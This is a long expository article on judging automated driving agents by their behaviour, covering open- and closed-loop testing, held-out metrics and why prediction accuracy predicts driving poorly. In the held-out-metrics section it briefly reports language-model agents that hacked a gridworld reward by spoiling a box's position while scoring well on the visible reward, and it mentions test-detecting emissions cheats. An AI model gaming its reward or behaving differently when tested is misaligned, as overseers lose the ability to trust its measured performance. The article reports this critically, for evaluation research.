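# Architecture-independent evaluation of driving agents

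## What is judged when a driving agent is judged by its behaviour

Architecture-independent evaluation compares automated driving systems by the motion of the vehicles they drive. The evaluator measures things like collisions, red lights run, progress along the route or harsh braking, and ignores how the software arrived at its commands. This approach is needed because driving systems have no common design. Some developers build the software out of separate parts, some train one neural network for the whole task, and many mix the two. A test written for the parts of one system may not apply to another, but the vehicle's motion can be measured for all of them.

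A driving agent, also called a policy, is any system that turns sensor data and a route instruction into driving. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the open-source driving simulator of that name, specifies these inputs and outputs. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, made up of camera images and measurements such as speed, and an instruction cₜ to turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction. It returns an action aₜ = π(oₜ, cₜ), where π is the policy and aₜ consists of three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The instruction contains no geometry, so the agent has to find the lane itself. Many newer agents instead output a planned path, given as a series of points for the next few seconds, which a separate controller converts into steering and pedal commands. The vehicle that the agent drives is called the ego vehicle.

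### Modular and end-to-end systems

A modular system splits this function into a chain of stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the usual ones as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a small modular system in which a network labelled each pixel of the camera image as road, pavement, lane marking, moving object or other static object. A rule-based planner with five states (follow the road, turn left, turn right, cross the junction, stop for a hazard) then chose the next points to drive to, and a standard feedback controller steered towards them. An engineer can inspect what passes between any two stages of such a system.

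Their end-to-end agent had no such interfaces. A single network took a camera image of 200 by 88 pixels, the current speed and the instruction, and output steering, throttle and brake. It had internal stages, but the vectors passed between them (512 numbers after the image stage) had no assigned meaning.

Current systems don't divide cleanly into modular and end-to-end, so these labels give an evaluator little information about how a system works. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) used "end-to-end" for any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, in however many stages. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the term overloaded, since many systems under that name keep explicit lanes, objects or maps of occupied space inside them. Waymo, which runs driverless cars, says in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous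 Driving* (2025) that it trains its whole model jointly, but that the model also produces explicit objects and road-map elements. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end network, and Wayve trains a single network for the entire task.

An evaluator can start on a modular system by testing its parts, for example by showing the perception module thousands of labelled images and counting the pedestrians it finds. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, call this approach extremely fruitful but add that it applies only to modular systems. The end-to-end network in the simulator has no list of pedestrians to check. An evaluator could train an extra read-out on its internal numbers, but the score would depend partly on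 the read-out, and a poor score would not prove that the network fails to brake for people. Component scores are an uncertain guide even when comparing two modular systems. Guan and colleagues note that detection metrics may relate only weakly to planning. A plain detection count, for instance, gives the same weight to a missed pedestrian on the far pavement as to one stepping off the kerb.

### Learning from a driver and learning from a reward

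Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of somebody else's driving. Each recorded moment i holds an observation, an instruction and the action that the driver took. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average gap between its output and the driver's action as small as possible. Codevilla and colleagues mostly used the squared gap, a standard choice:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

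Here F is the network and N is the number of recorded moments. If the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees and the network outputs 7, that moment adds 9 to the sum. The formula has no term for other cars, the kerb or an accident.

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own driving, usually in a simulator, instead of from recordings of a human driver. It receives a number, called the reward, for what it does, and training raises the total reward it can expect. Developers have to define this reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a weighted sum of five terms. Speed and distance covered towards the goal raised the reward, while collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane lowered it. Their agent practised for the equivalent of 12 days of driving, while the imitation agent had about 14 hours of human driving to copy. Developers now often combine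 the two methods. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that are first trained by imitation and then refined, frequently by reinforcement learning.

### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose a delivery van has stopped half in the lane. In a recording of the scene, a human driver slows from 36 km/h, waits behind the van for an oncoming car to pass, and then steers round it. The clip lasts twenty seconds and has 200 frames, at ten frames a second.

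In open-loop evaluation, the agent receives the frames of a recorded human drive one at a time, and the evaluator compares each output with what the driver did. Suppose the agent would begin to brake half a second late. At ten frames per second, only five of the recording's 200 frames would have an error, so the average would hardly change. On the sixth frame, the car is where the human driver put it, already slowing, and the agent continues as if it had made no mistake.

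In closed-loop evaluation, the agent controls the car. At 36 km/h a car covers five metres in half a second, so if the agent brakes equally hard but half a second later, the car ends up five metres closer to the van. If there is no room for that, the agent has to brake harder or swerve into the path of the oncoming car, whose driver may brake in turn. The camera images then no longer match any frame of the recording. Yang and colleagues point out that small errors can accumulate in this way, and that training data contain few examples of recovery.

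Comparison with a recorded driver can also penalise safe driving. An agent that would wait behind the van three seconds longer than the human did collects errors on thirty frames, six times as many as the late braker, although the wait endangers nobody. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) points out that open-loop evaluation treats human driving as the ground truth. The alternative is a closed-loop simulator, which has to model how other people react and what the sensors would have recorded. The same paper describes both as open problems, so the simulated street differs from the real one.

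Non-reactive simulation falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The ego vehicle follows the agent's plan, but other vehicles repeat their recorded motion even if the ego vehicle is in their way. NAVSIM, a benchmark made from real recordings, runs this kind of simulation for a few seconds. Yang and colleagues class its first version as open-loop because the agent plans once and gets no feedback.

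### Three quantities under one word

A developer who reports good "performance" may mean any of three quantities. The training objective is the number that training lowers or raises, such as the loss L(θ) or the total reward. Accuracy on unseen recordings is how closely the agent matches a driver on clips not used in training. Outcomes are what happened when the agent drove. Codevilla and colleagues measured three outcomes: the share of trips completed, the share of the distance to the goal covered, and the kilometres driven between infractions such as collisions or straying onto the pavement.

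The training objective and the accuracy measure need not use the same formula. Codevilla and colleagues sorted their training data into eight groups by steering angle and sampled each group equally, because straight driving would otherwise dominate the data. They therefore minimised a weighted error, which gave turns more influence than a plain average over the recordings would.

The gap between accuracy and outcomes is of another kind, because it can remain even when an agent copies its driver perfectly. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), the human driver who supplied the simulator training data kept below 60 km/h and tried to avoid cars and pedestrians, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A network that copied this driver perfectly would have zero loss, and zero error on fresh recordings of the same driver. It would also run red lights as the driver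 did, and more data from that driver would not help. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the outcome metrics. Dosovitskiy and colleagues allowed all their agents to ignore traffic lights, so running a red light was not counted against any agent in their comparison.

Accuracy seems to be a poor stand-in for driving in general, not only in such cases. Codevilla and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with driving performance, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant correlation among newer agents.

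An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no recorded driver to match, and its training objective may itself consist of outcomes such as collisions. This removes the difference between the training objective and the outcomes but creates another problem, because the evaluator may be counting exactly what the agent was trained to optimise.

### Held-out metrics and their degrees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small problems on a grid. In each one, the agent practises with a reward function R, which it receives, and is tested with a performance function R*, which captures what the designers want and which the agent never observes. In one problem, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one per step, and a box blocks its way. Pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, carries no penalty under R but a 10-point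 penalty under R*.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models averaged 32.32 on the visible reward and 22.82 on the hidden reward for this problem. If the penalty was still 10 points, the difference of 9.5 means that the models spoiled the box's position in nearly every run. Someone who looked only at the visible reward would have seen a moderately successful agent.

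The driving counterpart of R* is a held-out metric, meaning an outcome metric that nobody used to train the agent, tune it or choose among its versions. In practice, metrics are held out to varying degrees.

1. The metric serves as a loss or reward. Yang and colleagues describe developers who take NAVSIM's own scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. A high NAVSIM score afterwards shows mainly that the training worked.
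2. The developers tune settings by the metric or pick the version that scores best on it. Luck alone then improves the result. Take twenty equally good versions, each of which should have five collisions on a test route: if collisions occur independently, the best of the twenty will show between one and two on average.
3. The developers know the metric but make no use of it. Knowledge can still leak into design, because a team that knows a test counts collisions but not near misses has no reason to leave wide gaps.
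4. The developers do not know the metric.

Only metrics of the last two degrees count as held out. Leike and colleagues hid a metric from the agent, which is a weaker condition than hiding it from the people who build the agent. They mention the emissions scandal, in which some diesel cars behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, a way of defeating a test that doesn't require training on it.

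Testing an agent on held-out data does not make the metric held out. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested their agents in a second town that none had seen in training. Their reinforcement-learning agent was by far the worst at reaching its destination, but in three of four conditions it drove farther between collisions with pedestrians than the other two agents. In the unseen town with unseen weather, it drove 2.99 km between such collisions, against 1.46 km for the modular agent and 1.41 km for the imitation agent. The researchers suggest that this is because the agent received a large negative reward for hitting pedestrians, which means the metric was not new to it even though the streets were. The imitation agent's loss had no collision term, so for that agent the same metric is much closer to being held out. An evaluator therefore has to establish how far a metric is held out separately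 for each agent in a comparison.

### What independence of architecture requires

The three agents in the CARLA experiment had almost no components in common, but their results are comparable because they all faced the same tests. Each agent had to reach a destination within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h, with 25 trials for each combination of task, town and set of weathers. On the hardest task, with traffic and pedestrians, the modular agent completed 77% of trips in the training town and weather, the imitation agent 83% and the reinforcement-learning agent 7%. In the new town, the figures fell to 24%, 38% and 2%.

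The inputs were not quite equal, however. The modular agent used an auxiliary camera to find its lane in left turns, while the imitation agent had only a forward-facing camera. It is unclear from the published figures how much the auxiliary camera helped. A fair comparison gives every agent the same *permitted* inputs. An agent may ignore a sensor that the rules allow, but it should not have one that the rules deny to a rival. The same applies to detailed maps and to exact positions that only a simulator can supply.

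The scoring must also be the same for every agent and apply to the resulting motion. This needs care when one agent outputs pedal commands and another a path, because a sluggish controller can cut a corner that the planned path went round. Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report the controller, any safety filter around the agent and how the agent recovers from deviations. They warn that comparisons of architecture otherwise often become comparisons of "hidden evaluation machinery". An evaluator can prescribe one controller for everybody, to compare agents without differences in their controllers, or treat each team's controller as part of its agent, to compare complete systems. Either choice is defensible.

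Architecture may still affect safety, and people in the industry disagree about how. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president argued that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, a view that also suits Waymo's commercial position. Tesla's AI chief, quoted in Understanding AI, granted that modular code was much easier to debug but said that writing human values into it had proved really difficult. An evaluator need not settle this in advance. If a design has a characteristic weakness, it should appear in the outcomes, but only under conditions that provoke it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found such a case in their easiest task, driving straight along an empty road. The modular and imitation agents' success rates were within five percentage points of each other in the training conditions, in the new town and in new weather. When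 the town and weather were both new, the modular agent's perception failed systematically, leaving its planner without a usable road to follow, and its success rate dropped to 50%, against 80% for the imitation agent.

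## Does prediction accuracy tell how well an agent drives?

An evaluator can measure prediction accuracy from recordings alone, without a vehicle or simulator and without endangering anyone. Any agent that outputs a path or a steering command can be tested this way. If accuracy reliably predicted how well agents drive, an evaluator could rank them without letting any of them drive. Most of the evidence, but not all, suggests that it does not.

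### How small errors compound

In closed loop, as with the car that braked late behind the van, a mistake puts the agent in a position that the human driver was never in. Training data contain few images from such positions, so the agent is more likely to err again, which takes the car even farther from where the human drove. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) traces the problem to the standard machine learning assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Driving violates this assumption because the agent's actions affect what it sees later. The paper shows that errors then compound, and that the bound on how much worse the agent can do than the human grows with the square of the time horizon.

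A simple worst case shows where the square comes from. Suppose an agent makes T decisions in a row, and in situations that the human driver might have reached it makes a mistake with probability ε. A step costs 1 if the car is somewhere it should not be, and 0 otherwise. On a recording, the expected number of mistakes is εT. Now let the agent drive, and assume that it never recovers. A mistake at step t then spoils all the T − t + 1 steps that are left, including the current one. Adding this up over all steps gives

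expected cost ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

If an agent makes ten decisions a second, a 20-second clip has T = 200 steps. With one mistake per thousand decisions, the agent would on average make 0.2 mistakes on the recording, but when driving it could spend up to 20.1 steps, or about two seconds, in the wrong place. For a 40-second clip, the averages are 0.4 mistakes and up to 80.2 steps. Doubling the clip length therefore doubles the mistakes on the recording but roughly quadruples the time the agent could spend in the wrong place.

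This quadratic growth is a worst case. If the agent always got back on course within five steps, each mistake would put it off course for at most five steps, and the expected number of steps off course in a 200-step drive would be about 1 instead of 20. Two agents with the same error rate on recordings can therefore differ by a factor of twenty in how long they spend off course, depending on how well they recover. Recordings of good driving contain few situations that would test recovery.

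Developers have tried to fix the problem in training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, in which the learner drives, an expert labels the situations it gets into, and these are added to the training data. One of its tests was steering a car in a racing game. Guan and colleagues describe a later agent, ChauffeurNet, whose developers added artificial disturbances to the recorded driving for a similar reason. Neither method changes what an ordinary accuracy test measures, so an agent may get much better at recovering with little improvement in its prediction error.

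Average error also ignores the order in which errors occur. Suppose one agent always heads one degree too far left, while another switches between one degree left and one degree right every tenth of a second. Both have the same average error. At 36 km/h, the first car drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres a second and is 1.7 metres off after ten seconds, which is enough to leave most lanes. The second car wobbles by less than two centimetres.

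### Rare errors and safe alternatives

Averaging can also obscure a rare but dangerous error. An agent whose path is 0.30 metres off on 999 clips and ten metres off on one, where it steers into oncoming traffic, has an average displacement error of 0.31 metres. A second agent that is 0.35 metres off on every clip, but never in danger, gets a worse score.

An average of any kind can obscure rare failures, including an average of outcome metrics. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) examined an agent called DiffusionDrive on the NAVSIM benchmark, whose PDM Score runs from 0 to 100 and drops to zero if the planned path causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or goes in the wrong direction. DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 but scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or about one in nineteen. Sural and Rajkumar modified the agent to avoid such cases and cut them to 340. The average rose by only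 2.2 points, to 90.3, although the agent failed about half as often.

Displacement error can also penalise safe driving, as with the agent that waited behind the van longer than the human did, and squared displacement error can even favour a crash. If an obstacle sits in the middle of a wide lane, half of all drivers might pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right. An agent that always passes on the left matches half the recordings exactly and is three metres off on the others, so its mean squared error is 4.5. An agent that drives straight into the obstacle is always 1.5 metres off, so its mean squared error is 2.25. With plain distance instead of squared distance, both agents have a mean error of 1.5 metres.

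Displacement error also doesn't account for what is on either side of the recorded path. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of an agent that changes lanes on a motorway when the human driver did not. Moving left and moving right can produce the same error, even if the left lane is empty and there is a car in the right one.

### Codevilla and colleagues' 45 networks

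Codevilla and colleagues tested how large the effect is in practice, and later work on the question builds on their experiment. They trained 45 networks to drive in the CARLA simulator by imitating an automated expert, which knew the exact map and the position of every other road user. The networks differed in the amount of training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), depth (4 to 12 layers), loss function, the cameras that supplied the training images and a few other settings. At eleven points during training, they measured each network's steering error on recordings and also had it drive 25 trips. The main results come from a town and weather that were not used in training.

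The researchers kept the half of the networks with the lower steering error and calculated how strongly that error correlated with the share of trips completed. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Less error should go with more success, so only the size matters here. With recordings from one forward-facing camera on the expert's own path, the usual set-up at the time, the correlation was 0.39. A straight line through the data therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared).

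The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments in which the expert had to correct the steering after the researchers disturbed it. It reached 0.77 with images from two additional cameras, facing 30 degrees to the left and right. A camera that faces sideways shows roughly what the car would see after turning out of its lane, so both changes test the network on situations away from the expert's path. These results fit the account of compounding errors well and suggest that the choice of recordings matters at least as much as the error formula.

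Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed could drive straight for a while, then turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. When the researchers plotted its steering over time, it looked no worse overall than the other network's, and both often differed from the expert's. One visible difference was that the network that crashed made a large error in a single turn, which had little effect on its average.

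Codevilla and colleagues also tried several other formulas, among them the thresholded relative error (TRE). It is the share of moments at which the network's steering is off by more than a set fraction of the expert's steering:

TRE = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ |âᵢ − aᵢ| ≥ α|aᵢ| ]

Here aᵢ is the expert's steering angle at moment i, âᵢ is the network's, and N is the number of moments. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.1. If the expert steers 20 degrees and the network 21.5, the allowance is 2 degrees and the moment doesn't count as an error. If the expert steers 1 degree and the network 2.5, the allowance is 0.1 degrees and the moment counts as an error. The squared error is 2.25 in both cases. The formula is strict on nearly straight roads. In the detailed comparison, between 89% and 98.5% of all moments counted as errors, so the ranking depends on small differences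 between high error rates.

On recordings from the single camera, the correlation with success was 0.64 for TRE and 0.61 for plain absolute error. Weighting the error by speed did not improve the correlation further, though it seems sensible because a steering mistake matters more in a fast car.

The researchers then tested whether prediction error could guide the choices a developer ordinarily makes. For each of six settings, such as the amount of data or the loss function, they compared networks that differed only in that setting and checked whether the one with the lowest error was also the best driver. Doing this in two towns gave 12 cases. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of them, and the network with the lowest TRE was the best in 10. Choosing at random would have been right in 4.75 cases on average, given the number of candidates and ties in each group,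 so squared error was barely better than chance for choosing settings.

The exact counts are only a rough guide. Each test had 25 trips, so a single trip changes the result by four percentage points, and in several of the groups the best driver led by only one trip. This noise also lowers the correlations, because even a perfect measure of a network's ability could not predict its luck on 25 trips. The networks learned only to steer, while the expert operated the throttle and brake, so the experiment could not test what happens when an agent brakes too late.

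### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Aich and colleagues repeated the exercise under harder conditions. Their agents controlled speed as well as steering, and drove 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. All 82 agents were variants of one design, TransFuser, which combines camera images with laser scans. They differed in the image network, the length of training, whether they received laser scans, and how much of the network the researchers had randomly disabled. The main outcome was the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of each route the agent completes by a penalty for infractions.

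The older measures did worse here than in the original experiment. TRE had a correlation of 0.56 with the Driving Score. Codevilla and colleagues' best single-camera measure, which only checks whether the agent steers left, right or straight on when the expert does, fell from 0.65 to 0.22. Both did worse than final displacement error, which is easy to calculate from a planned path. A measure that works well for one set of agents and streets evidently may not work well for another.

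Aich and colleagues suspected that agents fail mostly in situations where they are unsure, and gave errors in such situations more weight. Their method relies on dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of a network during training. If dropout stays on during testing, the same input gives a slightly different output each time. The evaluator runs each recorded moment i through the network K times and takes the variance uᵢ of the K outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty-weighted error is then

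UWE = Σₜ βₜ · (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢ^γ · Lₜ(aᵢ, âᵢ)

where Lₜ stands for basic errors such as the squared and the absolute error, γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights βₜ mix the basic errors. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent makes the same error at two moments, with a variance of 0.01 at one and 0.25 at the other. The error at the uncertain moment then counts 25 times as much.

This measure reached a correlation of 0.69, which was 0.08 above the best older measure. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the variance came from disagreement among several separately trained networks instead of from dropout. The improvement looks real but is probably slightly overstated. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights βₜ, and an optimised formula tends to do less well on agents that weren't used to fit it. Some of the 82 variants were also copies with part of the network disabled at random, which might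 favour a measure based on disabling parts at random, although the researchers describe the two uses as independent.

Two further tests used small vehicles in the real world. In the first, a robot car drove an indoor course with traffic lights and mechanical toys that crossed its path, and the weighted error had the highest correlation with every outcome. In the second, a converted radio-controlled car drove a longer route across a pedestrian plaza, and the plain error of the combined steering and throttle commands tracked the Driving Score better than the weighted error did.

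The main difficulty for an evaluator of sealed agents is access. Someone who can only feed in images and read off a path cannot switch on dropout inside the network or obtain several separately trained copies. An agent built from hand-written rules has no dropout at all. Even with access, the score leaves out an agent's most confident mistakes, because an agent that gives the same wrong answer in all K runs has a variance of zero.

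An evaluator may be able to partly avoid this problem by taking the uncertainty weights from a network of their own. Aich and colleagues also calculated the weights once, from a single network, and used them for all the others. The correlation was 0.67 with weights from a briefly trained network and 0.73 with weights from a fully trained one. Used this way, the weights are a rating of how difficult each recorded moment is, and the evaluator could apply them to the errors of a sealed agent. However, all the variants shared one basic design, so it is unclear whether moments that are difficult for one kind of agent are also difficult for another.

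### The nuPlan challenge of 2023

The correlations so far have been weak but in the expected direction. However, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared agents with very different designs and found that better prediction went with worse driving. The agents were tested in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. It gives agents the exact map and the positions of all road users, so it tests planning without perception. Its open-loop score measures how closely an agent predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score depends on collisions, road-keeping, progress, speed limits, time to collision and comfort during 15 seconds of driving, while other cars either repeat their recorded motion or react to the cars ahead of them. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

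The simplest planner in the comparison was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following a lane that dates from 2000. It sets the acceleration as

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the car ahead, s* the safety margin, a the maximum acceleration and δ a constant. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the gap s shrinks towards s*, the last term approaches 1 and the car stops accelerating or brakes.

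PDM-Open, at the other extreme, is a small network that receives only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route. It achieved the best open-loop score without any information about other vehicles.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reacting traffic | Closed-loop score, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned, blind to other cars | 86 | 54 | 50 |
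| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | rules and simulation | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned addition | 84 | 92 | 93 |

Without the hybrid, the correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score in reacting traffic is about −0.92, though six planners are a small sample. Dauner and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a scene in which IDM stayed on the road but chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it had to drive, its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score in reacting traffic from 77 to 54.

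PDM-Closed improves on IDM by comparing options before it acts. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed, then scores the results and follows the best path. If even the best path leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, so in their hybrid planner, Dauner and colleagues had a network adjust only the later part to look more like human driving. The car drove as before, but the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. When the network could adjust the entire path, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score in traffic that reacts to the car fell to 58.

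An early version of the hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The organisers ranked entries by the average of the open-loop score and both closed-loop scores. The winner scored 90, and the next two entries scored 87 and 85. Going by the scores in the table, PDM-Closed without the adjustment would have averaged about 76 and finished behind both of those entries, even though its driving was the same as the hybrid's.

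The closed-loop comparison also has weaknesses. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's, so its closed-loop score is not a held-out metric and probably overstates its lead over the networks. IDM has no such function and still beat every network, but it led PlanCNN by only three to five points. Perfect maps and perception may also help rule-based planners. The learned planners date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may not rank below the rule-based planners. These problems don't affect the doubled open-loop score, because the driving was the same before and after.

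### Agents that predict well without cameras

Many developers of end-to-end agents had reported displacement errors on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore, as a measure of planning. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 21 numbers: the car's positions and headings in the past four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network had no camera or laser input and, unlike PDM-Open, did not have the centre line of the road. Its average displacement error over three seconds was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, a leading agent that used cameras.

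Some inputs contained part of the answer. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues derived the command from the recording, so "left" meant that the car would move more than two metres to the left within three seconds. Without the command, the error was 0.35 metres, still slightly below VAD's. The past positions are also questionable, because they come from the human's driving, not the agent's. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed them, kept the command and the rest of the ego status, and also got an error of 0.35 metres.

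Li and colleagues found that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. A car that has been going straight at a steady speed will usually continue to do so for three seconds, so predicting that it would continue at its current speed gave an average error of only 0.83 metres. This was lower than the error of some agents that used cameras but not ego status.

Even agents that have cameras may make little use of them. Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images. Its object detection fell to zero, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, about the same as that of UniAD, another leading agent, with working cameras. When they left the images intact and halved the speed reading, VAD's error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD's path depended mainly on its own motion, so its low error was poor evidence that it would stop for anything. Such shortcuts are a problem for behavioural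 testing in general, but a test with more turns and obstacles would have exposed this one.

Collision checks on the predicted paths were of limited help. Zhai and colleagues' network had an average collision rate of 0.19% against VAD's 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples among 4,819. They also found that the usual method, which divides the scene into half-metre cells, falsely detected collisions in about 2% of the paths that the human drivers had taken.

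Li and colleagues then measured how often the predicted path crosses the edge of the road, a check that none of the agents' developers had used. The network without cameras did so in 2.93% of cases, against 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. The three had ranked in the opposite order on displacement error. UniAD also has an optional final step that shifts its path away from other road users. In the version the researchers tested, this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The new check can also mislead, because a car that hardly moves will rarely cross the edge. When the researchers set VAD's speed reading to zero, its crossing rate fell to 1.23%.

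Averaging over mostly straight roads can make a useful component look harmful. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based agent to also recognise the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Turns made up only 13% of the test data, so the overall collision rate got worse, as did the displacement error.

Benchmarks that score outcomes on more varied scenes are harder to do well on without seeing the scene. In the NAVSIM results that Sural and Rajkumar compiled, a network given only ego status scored 65.6 points and UniAD scored 83.4. The gap is reassuring, but 65.6 still seems high for an agent that cannot see.

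### When accuracy does track driving

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 versions of one network, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. As they used more computation for training, and enlarged the network and the data together, the loss and the displacement errors both fell along smooth curves.

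Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted networks from this series to follow a route and tested them in 30-second simulations. Some other road users repeated their recorded motion, while others reacted to the car. Every tenth of a second, the network proposed 128 paths, and the simulator carried out the start of one that lay close to the rest. As training computation increased, the number of failed simulations fell along a curve similar to that of the loss. They concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, contrary to the common view in the field.

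A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Two of these three conditions are departures from human driving, so a network that imitates better should fail less often almost by definition. The published curve combines all three conditions, so it does not show how fast collisions alone declined. The researchers also adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive, using the same simulations on which they then counted failures. This adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it removes a difference in driving style that could have weakened the relation between prediction accuracy and failure rate.

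A smaller academic experiment avoids the problem with the definition because it measures collisions and departures from the road, neither of which depends on resembling a human driver. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes agents trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning on increasing numbers of scenes. In simulated driving on unseen scenes, both outcomes became rarer as the data grew, though the imitation agents levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. However, the experiment relates these outcomes to the amount of data, not directly to prediction error.

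Even taken at face value, Waymo's result applies only to networks that differ only in scale. Baniodeh and colleagues explain that earlier studies found no such relation because they compared agents with different architectures, sizes and training objectives, any of which could affect accuracy and driving differently. A relation that holds within each family of networks may not hold between families. Suppose that in family A, the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and failures fall from 100 to 50, while in family B, the loss falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and failures fall from 120 to 60. Lower loss means fewer failures within both families, but every version of B has a lower loss than every version of A, and the best version of B still fails more often than the best version of A.

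Prediction losses often can't be compared between agents. Waymo's network chooses each small movement from a fixed list, and its loss measures how much probability it gave to the movement that actually followed. A different list would give a different loss for the same driving, and an agent that outputs pedal commands has no such loss.

The results of Codevilla and colleagues seem to fit this reading. When only the amount of training data varied, networks with lower squared error in the new town completed more trips, except that the middle two of the four tied, and the differences were only one or two trips. When network depth varied, the shallowest network had the lowest error in the training town but completed only 68% of trips, against 76% for both deeper ones. All of these networks belonged to one family in the ordinary sense, so accuracy may be a reliable guide to driving only within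 a much narrower family.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined networks that predict the motion of other road users with separate planners. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases driving was as good or better with a network that had up to 86% fewer parameters. Driving quality also depended on whether the predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next and whether they suited the planner.

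A developer can check whether prediction accuracy indicates driving performance within a series of networks by having a few versions of very different sizes drive, then comparing their ranking by driving performance with their ranking by prediction error. It is wise to repeat the check after any change to the loss function, the cameras or the form of the output, because the relation between accuracy and driving performance has failed to hold across such changes. An evaluator comparing agents from several developers has no common series to calibrate on and will have to let the agents drive.

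## Choosing outcome metrics and combining them into a score

Each outcome metric applies a fixed rule to the vehicle's motion, for instance that its outline must not overlap another vehicle's. Any such rule will flag some harmless driving and miss some dangerous driving. Different rules fail in different situations, so evaluators use several metrics together. Most benchmarks then combine the metrics into one score, and the formula they use can change which agent ranks first, even when the measurements are the same.

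### Collisions and fault

The simplest collision metric counts every contact between the ego vehicle and anything else. Computing it takes no judgement, but it includes collisions in which another driver hits the ego vehicle while it is stopped at a red light.

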